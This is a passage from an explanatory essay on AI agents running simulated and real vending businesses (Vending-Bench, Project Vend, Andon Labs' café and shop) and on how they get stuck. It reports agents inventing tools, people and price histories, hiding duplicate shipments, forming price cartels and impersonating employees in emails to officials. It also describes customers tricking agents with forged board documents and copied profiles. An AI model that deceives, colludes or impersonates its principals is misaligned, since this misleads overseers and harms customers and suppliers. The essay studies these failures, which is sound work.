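After that, Claude stopped working. When a model replies without using a tool, the harness automatically reminds it to continue its mission. Claude answered one reminder at message 391 by declaring "The business is dead" and saying that it had surrendered all assets to the FBI. At message 411 it wrote an imitation of an entry in a federal crime database, in which it treated the attempts to make it continue as possible crimes and listed $24 as stolen and $476 as "under attack". At message 430 it wrote a notice in the name of the laws of physics, calling the business "metaphysically impossible". By message 471 it replied with only a bracketed sentence describing complete silence. The run ended about 600 messages later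 with an empty reply.

The reminder never changed, but Claude's replies moved further from the vending machine. A likely reason is that Claude was reading mostly its own recent text. The more legal notices its history contained, the more natural it was to write another, just as o3 repeated its own false statements in the anonymous developer's Pokémon tests. Refusing to use tools also cut Claude off from any correction. The clock presumably stopped, so no more morning reports arrived, and Claude needed a tool to check storage, where the missing goods had probably been for days.

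### The same mistake in other runs

Several models broke down after misunderstanding deliveries in the same way. In o3-mini's worst run, the model thought goods still in transit had been delivered and tried to find someone who could resolve the problem. Later it began to write sentences such as "I'll now advance the simulation to the next day" without calling the tool, and it continued this way for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. This stuck state was very simple, because the model intended the right action every time and only got the format of its request wrong. The harness could have reported the format error, but it sent a general reminder to use the tools instead.

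After a similar misunderstanding, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money. In the second-shortest Sonnet run, the machine sold badly because Claude didn't understand how to stock it, but Claude blamed the location. Claude looked into permits for a new site, tried to get a tax number and arranged meetings with vendors about other kinds of business.

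Backlund and Petersson point out that a person could easily have recovered from these situations by waiting for the second email or checking the storage again later. The agents also had the tools to do this, but they misdiagnosed the problem and worked hard on the wrong one.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku and the supplier

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, paid a simulated supplier named Adrian Everett $272.50 for goods and checked its storage once, before they arrived. It concluded that Everett had taken the money and sent nothing. The goods did arrive, but Haiku didn't check again.

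Haiku wrote to Everett every day, at first giving him 30 days' notice of legal action and gradually shortening this to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50, made up of the refund, $154 for 77 days of fees, and at least $30,500 for the destruction of its business. Haiku called Everett's response evasive, so he seems to have answered in some way, but his answer didn't prompt Haiku to go back to its storage.

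Later it ordered the sub-agent to prepare a "total nuclear legal intervention", with a small claims filing and a press release. The sub-agent could only stock the machine, collect cash, set prices and count goods. In a later version of the order, the claim had grown to $54,520.50 and covered 124 days. Meanwhile the daily fee was using up the money.

The loss that Haiku complained about was real and grew every day, but Haiku was causing it by not selling the goods. Its emails became more urgent as the daily fees added up. As with the blackout strategy at Mt. Moon, acting on a false belief produced new evidence that seemed to support the belief.

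### A run that recovered

Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar breakdown. At message 245 it said that its business had failed and it could not go on. More than 700 messages later it was still answering the reminders with text. It begged for something to do, offered to search for cat videos, and asked whether it was just a collection of algorithms. Like the "panic" of the later Gemini 2.5 Pro, these messages don't show that the model felt anything.

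Gemini then began to write about itself in the third person, as a character in a story. At message 1,002 the character reluctantly checks its inbox, and at message 1,081 it notices the date on an email it has seen before. The email about the goods was newer than the failed attempt to stock the machine, so Gemini correctly concluded that the goods had arrived after that attempt. It asked the sub-agent to stock the machine again and started to make sales.

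The information that ended Gemini's breakdown had been in its inbox all along, but Gemini took more than 800 messages to compare the two dates. It isn't clear whether the story helped. A character in a story has to do something next, and this one checked its email, while Claude's refusals left it nothing further to do. Gemini's replies also kept changing, which gave it more chances to happen on the right idea, much as repeated trips through Silph Co. did for Opus 4.5.

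### Did the agents fail because their memory was full?

Backlund and Petersson considered whether the agents broke down because models handle long inputs badly. For each model, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the input reached its 30,000-token limit. The input stopped growing once it reached that limit, so if growth were the problem, the trouble should have started before then.

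The better models kept selling long after their memory was full. Sonnet's memory was full after 51 days and its sales stopped after 102. For o3-mini, the figures were 52 and 86. Haiku, however, stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers concluded that a growing input could not be the only reason sales stopped.

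The researchers also tested GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger memories did worse, and they used their note-taking tools about as much as the others. The researchers attribute this to models getting worse at picking out what matters as the input grows. Another possibility is that a larger memory keeps an agent's old mistakes in view for longer. The result may also be partly due to chance, since only two of GPT-4o mini's five runs in the main experiment ended with a gain.

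These tests make it unlikely that the agents broke down because they had more text than they could handle. The models could accept between 100,000 and 2 million tokens, so 30,000 was far below their limit, and agents with only 10,000 tokens broke down too. The FBI run also fits the researchers' view, because it went wrong within 18 days, long before Sonnet's memory would normally have been full. Claude probably hadn't forgotten anything important when it misjudged the delivery.

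However, the paper's abstract goes further than its tests in suggesting that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits". Once the memory is full, every new message pushes out an old one, so an agent can lose track of an order weeks later, and a gap of 51 days doesn't rule out forgetting as the cause. The abstract also lists forgotten orders among the reasons runs failed.

The low correlation also depends on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 although its memory was not full until day 111. Its average and worst results are identical, which suggests that its figures come from one run. The correlation for the other eight models is about 0.81.

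A high correlation would not prove that full memories cause breakdowns either. Simulated time stops when an agent stops using its tools, so its memory can fill up with refusals on the same day it broke down. In that case, the breakdown determines the date the memory fills. Checking individual runs to see whether the fact an agent got wrong was still in its memory at the time would be more informative. In the delivery cases it often must have been, since the agent had just read the supplier's email.

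The tests also don't address context poisoning. An agent whose 30,000 tokens consist mostly of its own legal threats has plenty of memory, but most of it repeats the same mistake. Notes could have helped if the agents had used them to check facts, but Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad and never reread them.

### How far the simulator caused the loop

Nothing Claude wrote could have closed its business. The fee continued without explanation, and Claude received a reminder to continue a mission it believed was over. Only wholesalers answered emails, so its letters to the executives and the FBI presumably got no reply. In a real company, somebody would probably have told it that the contract was still running, or at least that it had written to the wrong address.

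The simulator's design also led to the original misunderstanding. When an email gives an expected delivery date, it is natural to count on having the goods that morning, but they may not arrive until later in the day. If the simulator had delivered overnight, many of these runs might have gone differently.

This explains why Claude came to see the fee as a crime and why the run had no end, but not why Claude gave up a business with $476 in the bank because of one late delivery. Other Sonnet runs made large profits in the same simulator. Haiku's breakdown didn't involve closing the business, and Haiku could check its storage at any time. The simulator made the mistake easy to make and gave little help in correcting it, but the agents could have recovered.

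Removing the fee did not keep GPT-4o mini from getting stuck either. In Backlund and Petersson's test without it, the model sold no more than before and got stuck in loops of waiting for the next day, apparently because nothing forced it to act.

*Vending-Bench* didn't test a version in which the agent could close the business. Claude would probably have closed it at message 245, and the run would have ended as an ordinary failure without the crime report. But an agent with this option might also close other healthy businesses over a late delivery. A better remedy might be to make the true state of the business harder to misread. A newer benchmark, *AutoVend* (2026), opens each simulated day with a table of the business's finances that lists goods in transit separately from those in the warehouse.

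### What Vending-Bench 2 changed

Andon Labs has since replaced the simulation with a longer and harsher one, *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent again starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but it has to run the business for a full year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or promise one thing and deliver another. Deliveries can be late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs based these complications on its experience with real vending machines.

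Other changes made the task clearer. The instructions now tell the agent that the company "will not provide any additional help or support", so the agent has less reason to look for executives. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders, and a larger memory of 69,000 tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a short summary of the rules.

The score is now the bank balance after a year. Unsold goods do not count, so hoarding stock no longer gives an advantage. The change also makes waiting expensive, because a year's fees total $730 and an agent that only skipped from day to day would run out of money after 250 days.

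For these reasons, the new scores are not directly comparable with those of 2025. On the leaderboard of late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was first with an average of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three newer models. GPT-6 Sol did best of the three with $14,428, while Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Opus 5.

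The results now vary less from run to run. Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$1,074 for GPT-6 Astra's five runs. The leaderboard doesn't include the method for calculating the margin, but a single run that collapsed at the start, as Sonnet's did in 2025, would have made it several times larger. Andon Labs also reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas the 2025 models did less and less over time.

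It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the models. The newer models are much stronger, but they also have clearer instructions, better notes and more memory than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had. Running Sonnet on the new version, or GPT-6 Astra on the old one, would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the setup.

The new version also has no recorded human result. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short independent description, treats this as the level of a skilled human and concludes that the best models reach only a small fraction of it. GPT-6 Astra averages about a quarter. But the $63,000 is a calculation of what a good strategy could earn, and the one person who played the original version earned much less than Claude did on average.

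### How newer models fail

The failures that Andon Labs described in 2026 look more like poor business decisions than a breakdown. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the model once paid a supplier before agreeing on the order, and the supplier had gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

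Claude Opus 4.8 came closest to the old pattern. It scored well below Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared its mistakes to those of much weaker models. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept around a dozen overlapping notes, including "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE".

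An agent that keeps rewriting its plan while its machine stands empty is at least partly stuck, even if it does nothing as extreme as writing to the FBI. Andon Labs suspected that memory was the cause. Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens at its highest reasoning setting as at the next one down, so it filled its context and had to summarise its history more than twice as often. It did much better at the lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

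This is compatible with the 2025 conclusion that memory limits were not to blame. The earlier experiment tested whether agents failed when their memory filled up, whereas Opus 4.8 may have failed because frequent summaries kept erasing what it had learned. Andon Labs called this a hypothesis and didn't report varying the number of summaries while keeping the amount of reasoning the same. The explanation also doesn't apply to every model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 scored below Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting, and that its scores varied little between settings.

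Fable 5's weak result contrasts with its win in Pokémon FireRed, a game it already knew in detail. In Vending-Bench, it could not have learned in advance which simulated supplier was honest.

The other new kind of failure is dishonesty, which shows how firmly some models now pursue the goal. In a variant called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same place and can write to each other. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel and raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it.

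Not every new model behaves like this. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. But Opus 5.5 invented a price history to bargain with a supplier, reducing each price it had actually paid by about a fifth. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes, as a policy, that it would not mention duplicate shipments.

Andon Labs counts a model's false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in its context window at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The rule is needed because, Andon Labs notes, models "misremember prices all the time", so the agents still hold false beliefs about their own businesses. They seem either to recover from these beliefs better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku did, or to make mistakes that matter less, because a wrong price costs a few dollars and doesn't convince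 the agent that it is ruined.

Newer models also often work out that they are in a simulation. Opus 4.8 reasoned about what "the sim" allowed, and Fable 5 considered not paying a customer because customers were part of the simulation. This may be another reason the spirals have become rarer, since a model that knows it is in a simulation is less likely to report a $2 fee to the police. This awareness also makes the scores a less reliable guide to how the same models would run a real shop.

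## Agents working with real people: Project Vend and the AI Village

In the simulated business, Claude could write to executives and the FBI, but nobody was there to correct it. Andon Labs soon tried a similar agent around people who could. In spring 2025, Anthropic gave Andon Labs space in its San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was then playing Pokémon on Twitch, ran a small shop there for Anthropic's staff for about a month. *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, is Anthropic's own account of the experiment.

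### A fridge in the office

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for payment. Staff called the agent Claudius. Its instructions said that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They included a name, an email address and a "home office". They also said that it was a digital agent, and that people at Andon Labs would restock the machine for an hourly fee and answer questions for free.

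Claudius could search the web, write emails, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging service. It could also keep notes, for instance on its balance and expected cash flow. But its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesalers without telling Claudius.

In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, Backlund and Petersson said they built the first version in about three days by reusing Vending-Bench's code and replacing the simulated parts. They expected Claudius to study which snacks sold well and adjust its orders, but staff asked it for odd things and it tried to get them. The founders had wanted an entrepreneur that would wait until several people asked for a product, but Claudius acted like an assistant and looked for it straight away.

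### Discounts that came back

Claudius did parts of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when someone wanted a particular chocolate milk, and it started a pre-order service after an employee suggested one. But the shop lost money, and Claudius did not reliably learn from its mistakes. After one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many cubes to sell for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

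Claudius's clearest repeated error was giving discounts. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes and then into applying them to prices it had already quoted. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would simplify its prices and abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

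The same model had gone wrong at Mt. Moon because it believed something false, but here it reached the right conclusion and then failed to act on it. It may have forgotten, since Anthropic named learning and memory as substantial problems in this phase, and a decision can drop out of the context window or go unread in its notes. Anthropic also suspected that it had trained Claude to be so helpful that it would agree to almost any request at once. If so, a new customer who asked for a discount would probably get one, whatever Claudius had decided the week before. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Claudius kept selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out.

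### The agent that claimed to be a person

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius sounded annoyed and threatened to look for "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight, it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

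The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius became alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security department.

Claudius then realised that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes now described a meeting with Anthropic security where it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. The meeting never took place, and nobody had played a joke on it. Claudius told the baffled staff about the supposed joke, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop. The episode lasted roughly a day, though Anthropic doesn't say exactly when it ended.

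The first correction made things worse. Claudius defended its invented conversation with Sarah by inventing a contract signing that it had attended in person. Attending in person requires a body, which may be how a mistake about a colleague grew into a mistake about itself. Its instructions may have contributed by describing an owner with a name and a home office, who would usually be a person, although they also said plainly that it was a digital agent. These are guesses, and Anthropic does not know what set off the confusion. Anthropic did point out that parts of the setup were deceptive, for example that the instructions said Claudius was communicating by email when it was using Slack.

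The story that ended the episode was as false as the ones before it, but it let Claudius drop the belief without contradicting its own history. According to the story, Claudius had said it was a person because someone had tampered with it as a joke, and the joke was now over. Claude 3.7 had also invented explanations at Mt. Moon, but each of those protected its false belief. False notes usually do harm, and this one helped largely by luck, because the episode fell on April Fool's Day.

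It is unclear how much the staff helped Claudius recover. They contradicted it repeatedly, and their objections gave it something to explain. But they had also contradicted it the evening before without success, and Anthropic could not say how it recovered.

### New models, tools and a manager

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept the shop open and changed it as they went. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers this later phase. Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7. Claudius got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, reminders it could set for itself and a way to collect payment before ordering. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Andon Labs also split the agent into parallel copies that handled separate conversations but shared some memory, so a single copy no longer had to switch between ten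 unfinished orders.

According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple prompt instruction that made Claudius check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. Prices tended to go up and delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. A fixed procedure suits an agent like this because the agent can avoid repeating a mistake without remembering it, or even agreeing that it was one.

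The most noticeable change was the addition of a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set Claudius sales targets and had to approve its financial decisions. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. Seymour denied more than a hundred requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. The generosity continued through refunds, which tripled in number, and store credits, which doubled. A refund gives up all the revenue from a sale, rather than only part of it as a discount does. Anthropic concluded that the business may have begun to make money in spite of Seymour.

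This may help explain why the discounts came back in the first phase. Claudius now had better records, and Seymour decided on each request as it came in, so neither needed to remember an earlier resolution in order to refuse. They still said yes most of the time, and an inclination to please explains this better than forgetting does.

Backlund said in the interview that Seymour started out strict but allowed exceptions when Claudius explained that a customer was in a difficult situation. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents agreed. Both ran on the same model, as Anthropic noted, and so shared its blind spots. The critic at Mt. Moon probably had the same weakness. A third agent, Clothius, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, worked out better because it had a separate job and didn't need to disagree with Claudius to be useful.

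By the end of 2025 the shop had largely stopped having loss-making weeks. It is impossible to tell from the figures how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept altering the setup and the phases were not clearly separated. Anthropic's employees had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which may explain part of the improvement.

Wall Street Journal reporters tested the setups of both phases in their newsroom. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, they persuaded the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5. Someone also produced an official-looking document stating that the company's board had suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Seymour discussed the document with Claudius and accepted it, and everything in the machine was free again.

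The founders were more positive in the spring of 2026, when the agents ran on a newer Sonnet model. Claudius quoted too-low prices less often, so it needed less supervision, and Seymour had moved on to new projects such as a mystery box. The two agents still got in each other's way. Seymour once ordered Claudius to leave a purchase to it, but Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't see the message until the order had gone through. Seymour replied that this was the third time and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job.

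### Nobody in the room

At night, when no customers were writing, Claudius and Seymour sometimes talked to each other until morning. In one conversation they congratulated each other on "eternal transcendence" for nearly 13 hours. Claudius recorded that it had written 27 notes on the journey and that the business had gone from nothing to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline". The founders once sorted the agents' messages by topic and found a cluster about religion and existence.

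Petersson hypothesizes that the agents' context windows filled up with each other's messages and held less and less outside input, until the agents reverted to tendencies from their training. Something like the first part of this probably happened in the FBI run. Anthropic eventually stopped the nightly talk with firmer instructions. A customer asking for a drink would probably have interrupted it too, since the agents talked this way mainly when left alone.

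Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) described the same escalation more generally. Models that read their own and each other's messages used increasingly dramatic language, and in extreme cases they treated the situation as so urgent that they stopped using their tools efficiently. Their messages to each other were consistently wordier and less professional than their messages to customers.

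The worst example began when customers were asking for refunds and the Andon Labs staff who paid out refunds by hand did not respond for a while. The supervising agent, running on Sonnet 4, noted that the task had been blocked for more than 30 minutes and called this a nuclear payment apocalypse that had destroyed its "empire". It wrote many passages like this and created notes and tasks of little practical use.

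Unlike most of the stuck agents in Pokémon, this one understood that it was blocked and that only a person could unblock it. A human manager would have told the customers that refunds would take until the next day and then done something else. The agent kept returning to the blocked task, and each entry in its record made the next one more alarming. The report doesn't describe how the crisis ended.

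### Customers who help and customers who don't

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with more than 500 users. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. In one office, an agent running on Sonnet 4 declared a Happy Hour and sold everything for $1, including special orders. One customer added a Tesla Cybertruck to his order. Another bought $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

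A customer had asked the agent to put ratings for trust and business in every message, and throughout this period the agent seemed far more interested in these ratings than in profit. The man with the $50,000 in credit got ten out of ten for both, and the Happy Hour was going extremely well by this measure. Unlike in Vending-Bench, where customers can't change the score, a customer in the office could propose a different measure of success.

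The agent changed course after someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. It worked out that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 of revenue, sent Andon Labs an urgent request for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it whether its plan was feasible often got it back on track. Both staff and well-meaning customers could do this.

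A reminder of this kind contains no hint about the solution, unlike Zhang's advice to Gemini to talk to the Rocket Grunt twice. The agent already had the goal and the prices and only needed a reason to compare them. The reminder also worked better than Vending-Bench's automatic ones, probably because it addressed the specific problem.

Questions don't always help. An agent running on GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart, so that a person only had to press the final button. Axel, from Andon Labs, asked how it worked, and the agent described a script that logged in with stored credentials. He said he didn't believe the tool existed, and the agent replied that the script ran on a server where he couldn't see it. When he asked for the tool's name, the agent supplied one and a list of inputs. Finally he threatened to replace or shut down the agent. It then agreed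 to stop using the tool unless he re-enabled it, which still implied that the tool existed.

Each question prompted the agent to add details that it then had to stay consistent with. Claudius's story had grown in the same way, from Sarah to a blue blazer. After the threat, the agent changed what it promised to do but didn't withdraw the false claim. Andon Labs classed this as deception, while admitting that deception is hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness. The evidence is clearer in another case, where an agent running on OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b had invented a pricing team. When Petersson asked for names, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had none to give, then made up four.

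People corrected the agents most successfully when a single decision was at stake. Claudius and Seymour were about to sign a contract to sell onions in January at a price fixed in advance when an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids this. Seymour cancelled the plan and apologised. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge against thieves, but backed down when another employee told it that this was below California's minimum wage and that it had no authority to hire anyone. Ending discounts was harder because Claudius had to stick to the decision in every later conversation with customers who wanted them.

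An agent that accepts corrections from strangers will also accept false ones. When Claudius held a vote on a name for the new manager, one participant convinced it that every Apple employee supported him, and it credited his suggestion with 164,000 votes. Another persuaded it that the vote was about who should run the company, and Claudius announced that a man called Mihir was now the chief executive. Anthropic wrote that the project's overseers had to take back control, while Petersson remembered that Mihir resigned the next day.

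At one Andon Labs machine, people copied an employee's Slack profile and got the agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The harness was partly at fault because it showed the agent only users' names, which left it almost no way to tell the two profiles apart. Being less trusting would not have solved this, because the agent would then have ignored the real employee too. Andon Labs limited the damage by requiring a person to approve every purchase, and nobody received a cheap laptop.

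### A shop and a café in 2026

In 2026 Andon Labs gave its agents larger businesses. One agent, Luna, runs Andon Market, a shop on Union Street in San Francisco with a three-year lease and a budget of $100,000. Another, Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, has run a café in Stockholm since mid-April. According to Fortune (2026), each business has a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. People still do the physical work. The agents advertise jobs and interview applicants, but Andon Labs formally employs the staff, so nobody's livelihood depends on an agent's judgment alone.

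Mona bought a large quantity of fresh tomatoes two weeks before the opening, and they rotted. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It then tried to solve the tomato spoilage problem by ordering 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas responded with a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers can see Mona's strangest purchases. Willison (2026) quotes these details from Andon Labs.

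AP's *The barista is human* (2026) adds 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves to the list. On some days Mona ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Petersson blamed Mona's limited context window. Once an old order drops out of it, he said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

That would account for duplicate orders, and it suggests a simple remedy, which is for the harness to show Mona a list of recent orders every time it buys something. It accounts less well for the eggs. Mona could have realized that raw eggs are useless without a stove by thinking about the kitchen, even with no memory of earlier orders. Similarly, canned tomatoes were a plausible answer to spoilage, but Mona had stopped considering the sandwich.

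Corrections did not always last in Stockholm either. Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, expecting officials to answer a human more quickly. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, someone told Mona to stop, but it did so again under a different colleague's name. It may have forgotten the instruction or taken it to cover only the first colleague. A year earlier Claudius, which ran on a different company's model, had similarly gone back to its discounts after being corrected.

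That article's headline is generous. The café had taken more than $5,700 in sales when AP reported on it in May, but it had less than $5,000 of its budget left and was struggling to make a profit. Money is the closest thing these businesses have to a score, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent is stuck. New cafés usually lose money at first, and a bad month can result from the weather or the location as easily as from the manager. Progress is even harder to judge in the AI Village, a public experiment in which several agents use computers to pursue open goals, because it has neither a balance sheet nor an equivalent of Pokémon's badge count.

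In San Francisco, people who tried to visit Andon Market on weekends found it closed. Luna said it had decided to close on weekends in the early phase to give the team a break. When it checked its scheduling tool, it found that it had assigned staff to those days. Backlund said Luna had lost track of the tool and started managing the schedule in its own text files, which became a mess. Luna seems to have decided not to open after talking to the employees, and then cited the team's need for a break.

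A Pokémon viewer can see the character walking into the same wall, but the closed shop had a sensible explanation, and the mistake came to light because customers turned up and somebody asked. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the agent writes that it consults "the Board" when it meets broken tools, missing capabilities or strategic uncertainty. The schedule gave Luna none of these reasons to ask, since its tool worked and it was treating the closure as intentional.

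## What caused the stuck states and what ended them

The table compares eleven stuck states. Observers measured some in hours and others in steps or messages, so ranking them by duration is only approximate. The figures for Silph Co. and the Cinnabar Mansion cover the whole visit.

| Stuck state | Duration | False belief or missed object | Feedback available | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
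| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, blackouts at Mt. Moon | Up to 44 hours | Believed it had already crossed the cave | Kept finding itself back in the cave | A later review by the critic |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Cerulean City (Run 2) | Until the run ended at about 35,000 steps | Did not know it had to visit Bill | The way south stayed closed | Nothing; the run ended in a reset |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search for the TEA | Many hours, on several occasions | Believed it needed an item that the game does not contain | The guard turned it away every time | Unknown |
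| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Rocket Hideout maze | Unknown | Headed for a staircase that only looked close | Reached the same dead end | A harness change (the pathfinder) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Erika's Gym | Four days, 8,000 steps | Missed the tree it had to cut | Walked past the tree | Leaving and returning |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Silph Co. | Weeks, 50,000 steps | Thought items on the ground were worthless | A text label next to the Card Key | Chance |
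| Claude Opus 4.5, Cinnabar Mansion | Months, 112,000 steps | Could not connect switches with barriers | Barriers changed after each press | Mostly chance |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Victory Road | Months | Missed the floor switches or took them for decoration | Boulders on wrong tiles had no effect | A newer model |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, letter to the FBI | Nearly 900 messages | Believed its order had arrived, later that its business had closed | Stocking errors and a continuing fee | Nothing |
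| Gemini 2.0 Flash, vending machine | More than 800 messages | Believed its business had failed | A dated email in its inbox | Comparing two dates |
| Claudius, claim to be a person | About a day | Believed it had a body | Objections from staff | A second false story |

### How the agents got out

Gemini 2.0 Flash is the only agent in the table that clearly freed itself by checking its belief against a fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have done the same with the TEA, since it got past the guard, but nobody recorded how. Most of the other stuck states that ended did so after something around the agent changed. The critic intervened at Mt. Moon, Zhang added a tool in the Rocket Hideout, and Anthropic released a model that could get through Victory Road. At Erika's Gym, Claude's summaries had probably lost the old assumption by the time Claude returned.

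The label "chance" in the table is based on what viewers could see. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same situation can lead to a different action on another visit. Claude's recent history may also have been different on the trip when it picked up the Card Key, and the difference might be visible in a full log of the run. Opus 4.5's two longest stays ended without any sign that it had understood its mistake.

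### Stored beliefs and missed objects

In most of these cases, the agent forms a wrong belief, and the harness keeps it in the notes, the goals or the recent history. The agent then interprets later evidence to fit the belief. It considers only actions that would make sense if the belief were true, so it never tries the one that would expose the error. Gemini had no reason to buy a lemonade while it was looking for TEA, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no reason to check the storage of a business it considered closed. More feedback of the same kind did not help either of them.

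Other cases began with something the agent failed to see. If the harness had described the screen perfectly in words, Opus 4.6 would probably have solved the boulder puzzles in Victory Road much sooner, and Opus 4.5 would have read that a tree beside Erika's Gym could be cut down. The other kind of stuck state would probably have happened anyway. Gemini would still have searched for the TEA, because it was already playing mostly from text, and Opus 4.5 would probably still have had trouble in Silph Co., where a label already marked the Card Key as a character or an item.

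Even the two most visual cases involved more than failures of vision. Opus 4.5 noticed the tree on one lap, after it had given up looking for an open path, and Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed the odd floor tile but dismissed it. The Cinnabar Mansion fits neither group well, because Claude could see the barriers but lost track of how the switches had changed them.

### How much an agent remembers, and whether it is true

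The best observational evidence that memory was to blame is that Opus 4.6 deleted its description of a switch, a note that had been helping it until then. Agents also repeated decisions they had no record of, as when Mona ordered far too much bread. The strongest measured evidence is OpenAI's result on ARC-AGI-3, where the score nearly tripled once the harness stopped discarding the model's reasoning and old history.

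The best evidence against the idea that poor memory caused the stuck states comes from Erika's Gym, where forgetting seems to have helped Claude. In the anonymous developer's Pokémon tests, o3 stayed stuck longer because it remembered its own false statements so well. Backlund and Petersson also found that agents with larger memories ran their vending machines worse. These results are compatible with OpenAI's if what a memory contains matters more than its size.

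The kind of note matters too. The person who played Vending-Bench wrote down suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, which they would need again and could copy exactly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote daily summaries that included comments on whether the day had been good. It never reread them, but the researchers thought that writing them might still have helped it reason.

*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* provides the clearest test of memory by itself. Six models played four short games, usually three times, with no help, with a memory module, with a perception module, and with both. The memory module showed the model its recent moves and prompted it to reflect on the last one.

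In the number puzzle 2048, memory raised three models' scores from well below chance to about chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 57.8 to 102.5, GPT-4o from 70.4 to 107.0 and Llama 4 Maverick from 44.6 to 98.1, while random moves averaged 100.4. According to the researchers, models that don't reason at length before acting tended to repeat invalid moves. A model that sees the same board and has no history can choose the same useless move again, whereas a random player soon tries a different one. The memory module therefore got these models out of a small stuck state but did not make them good at the game.

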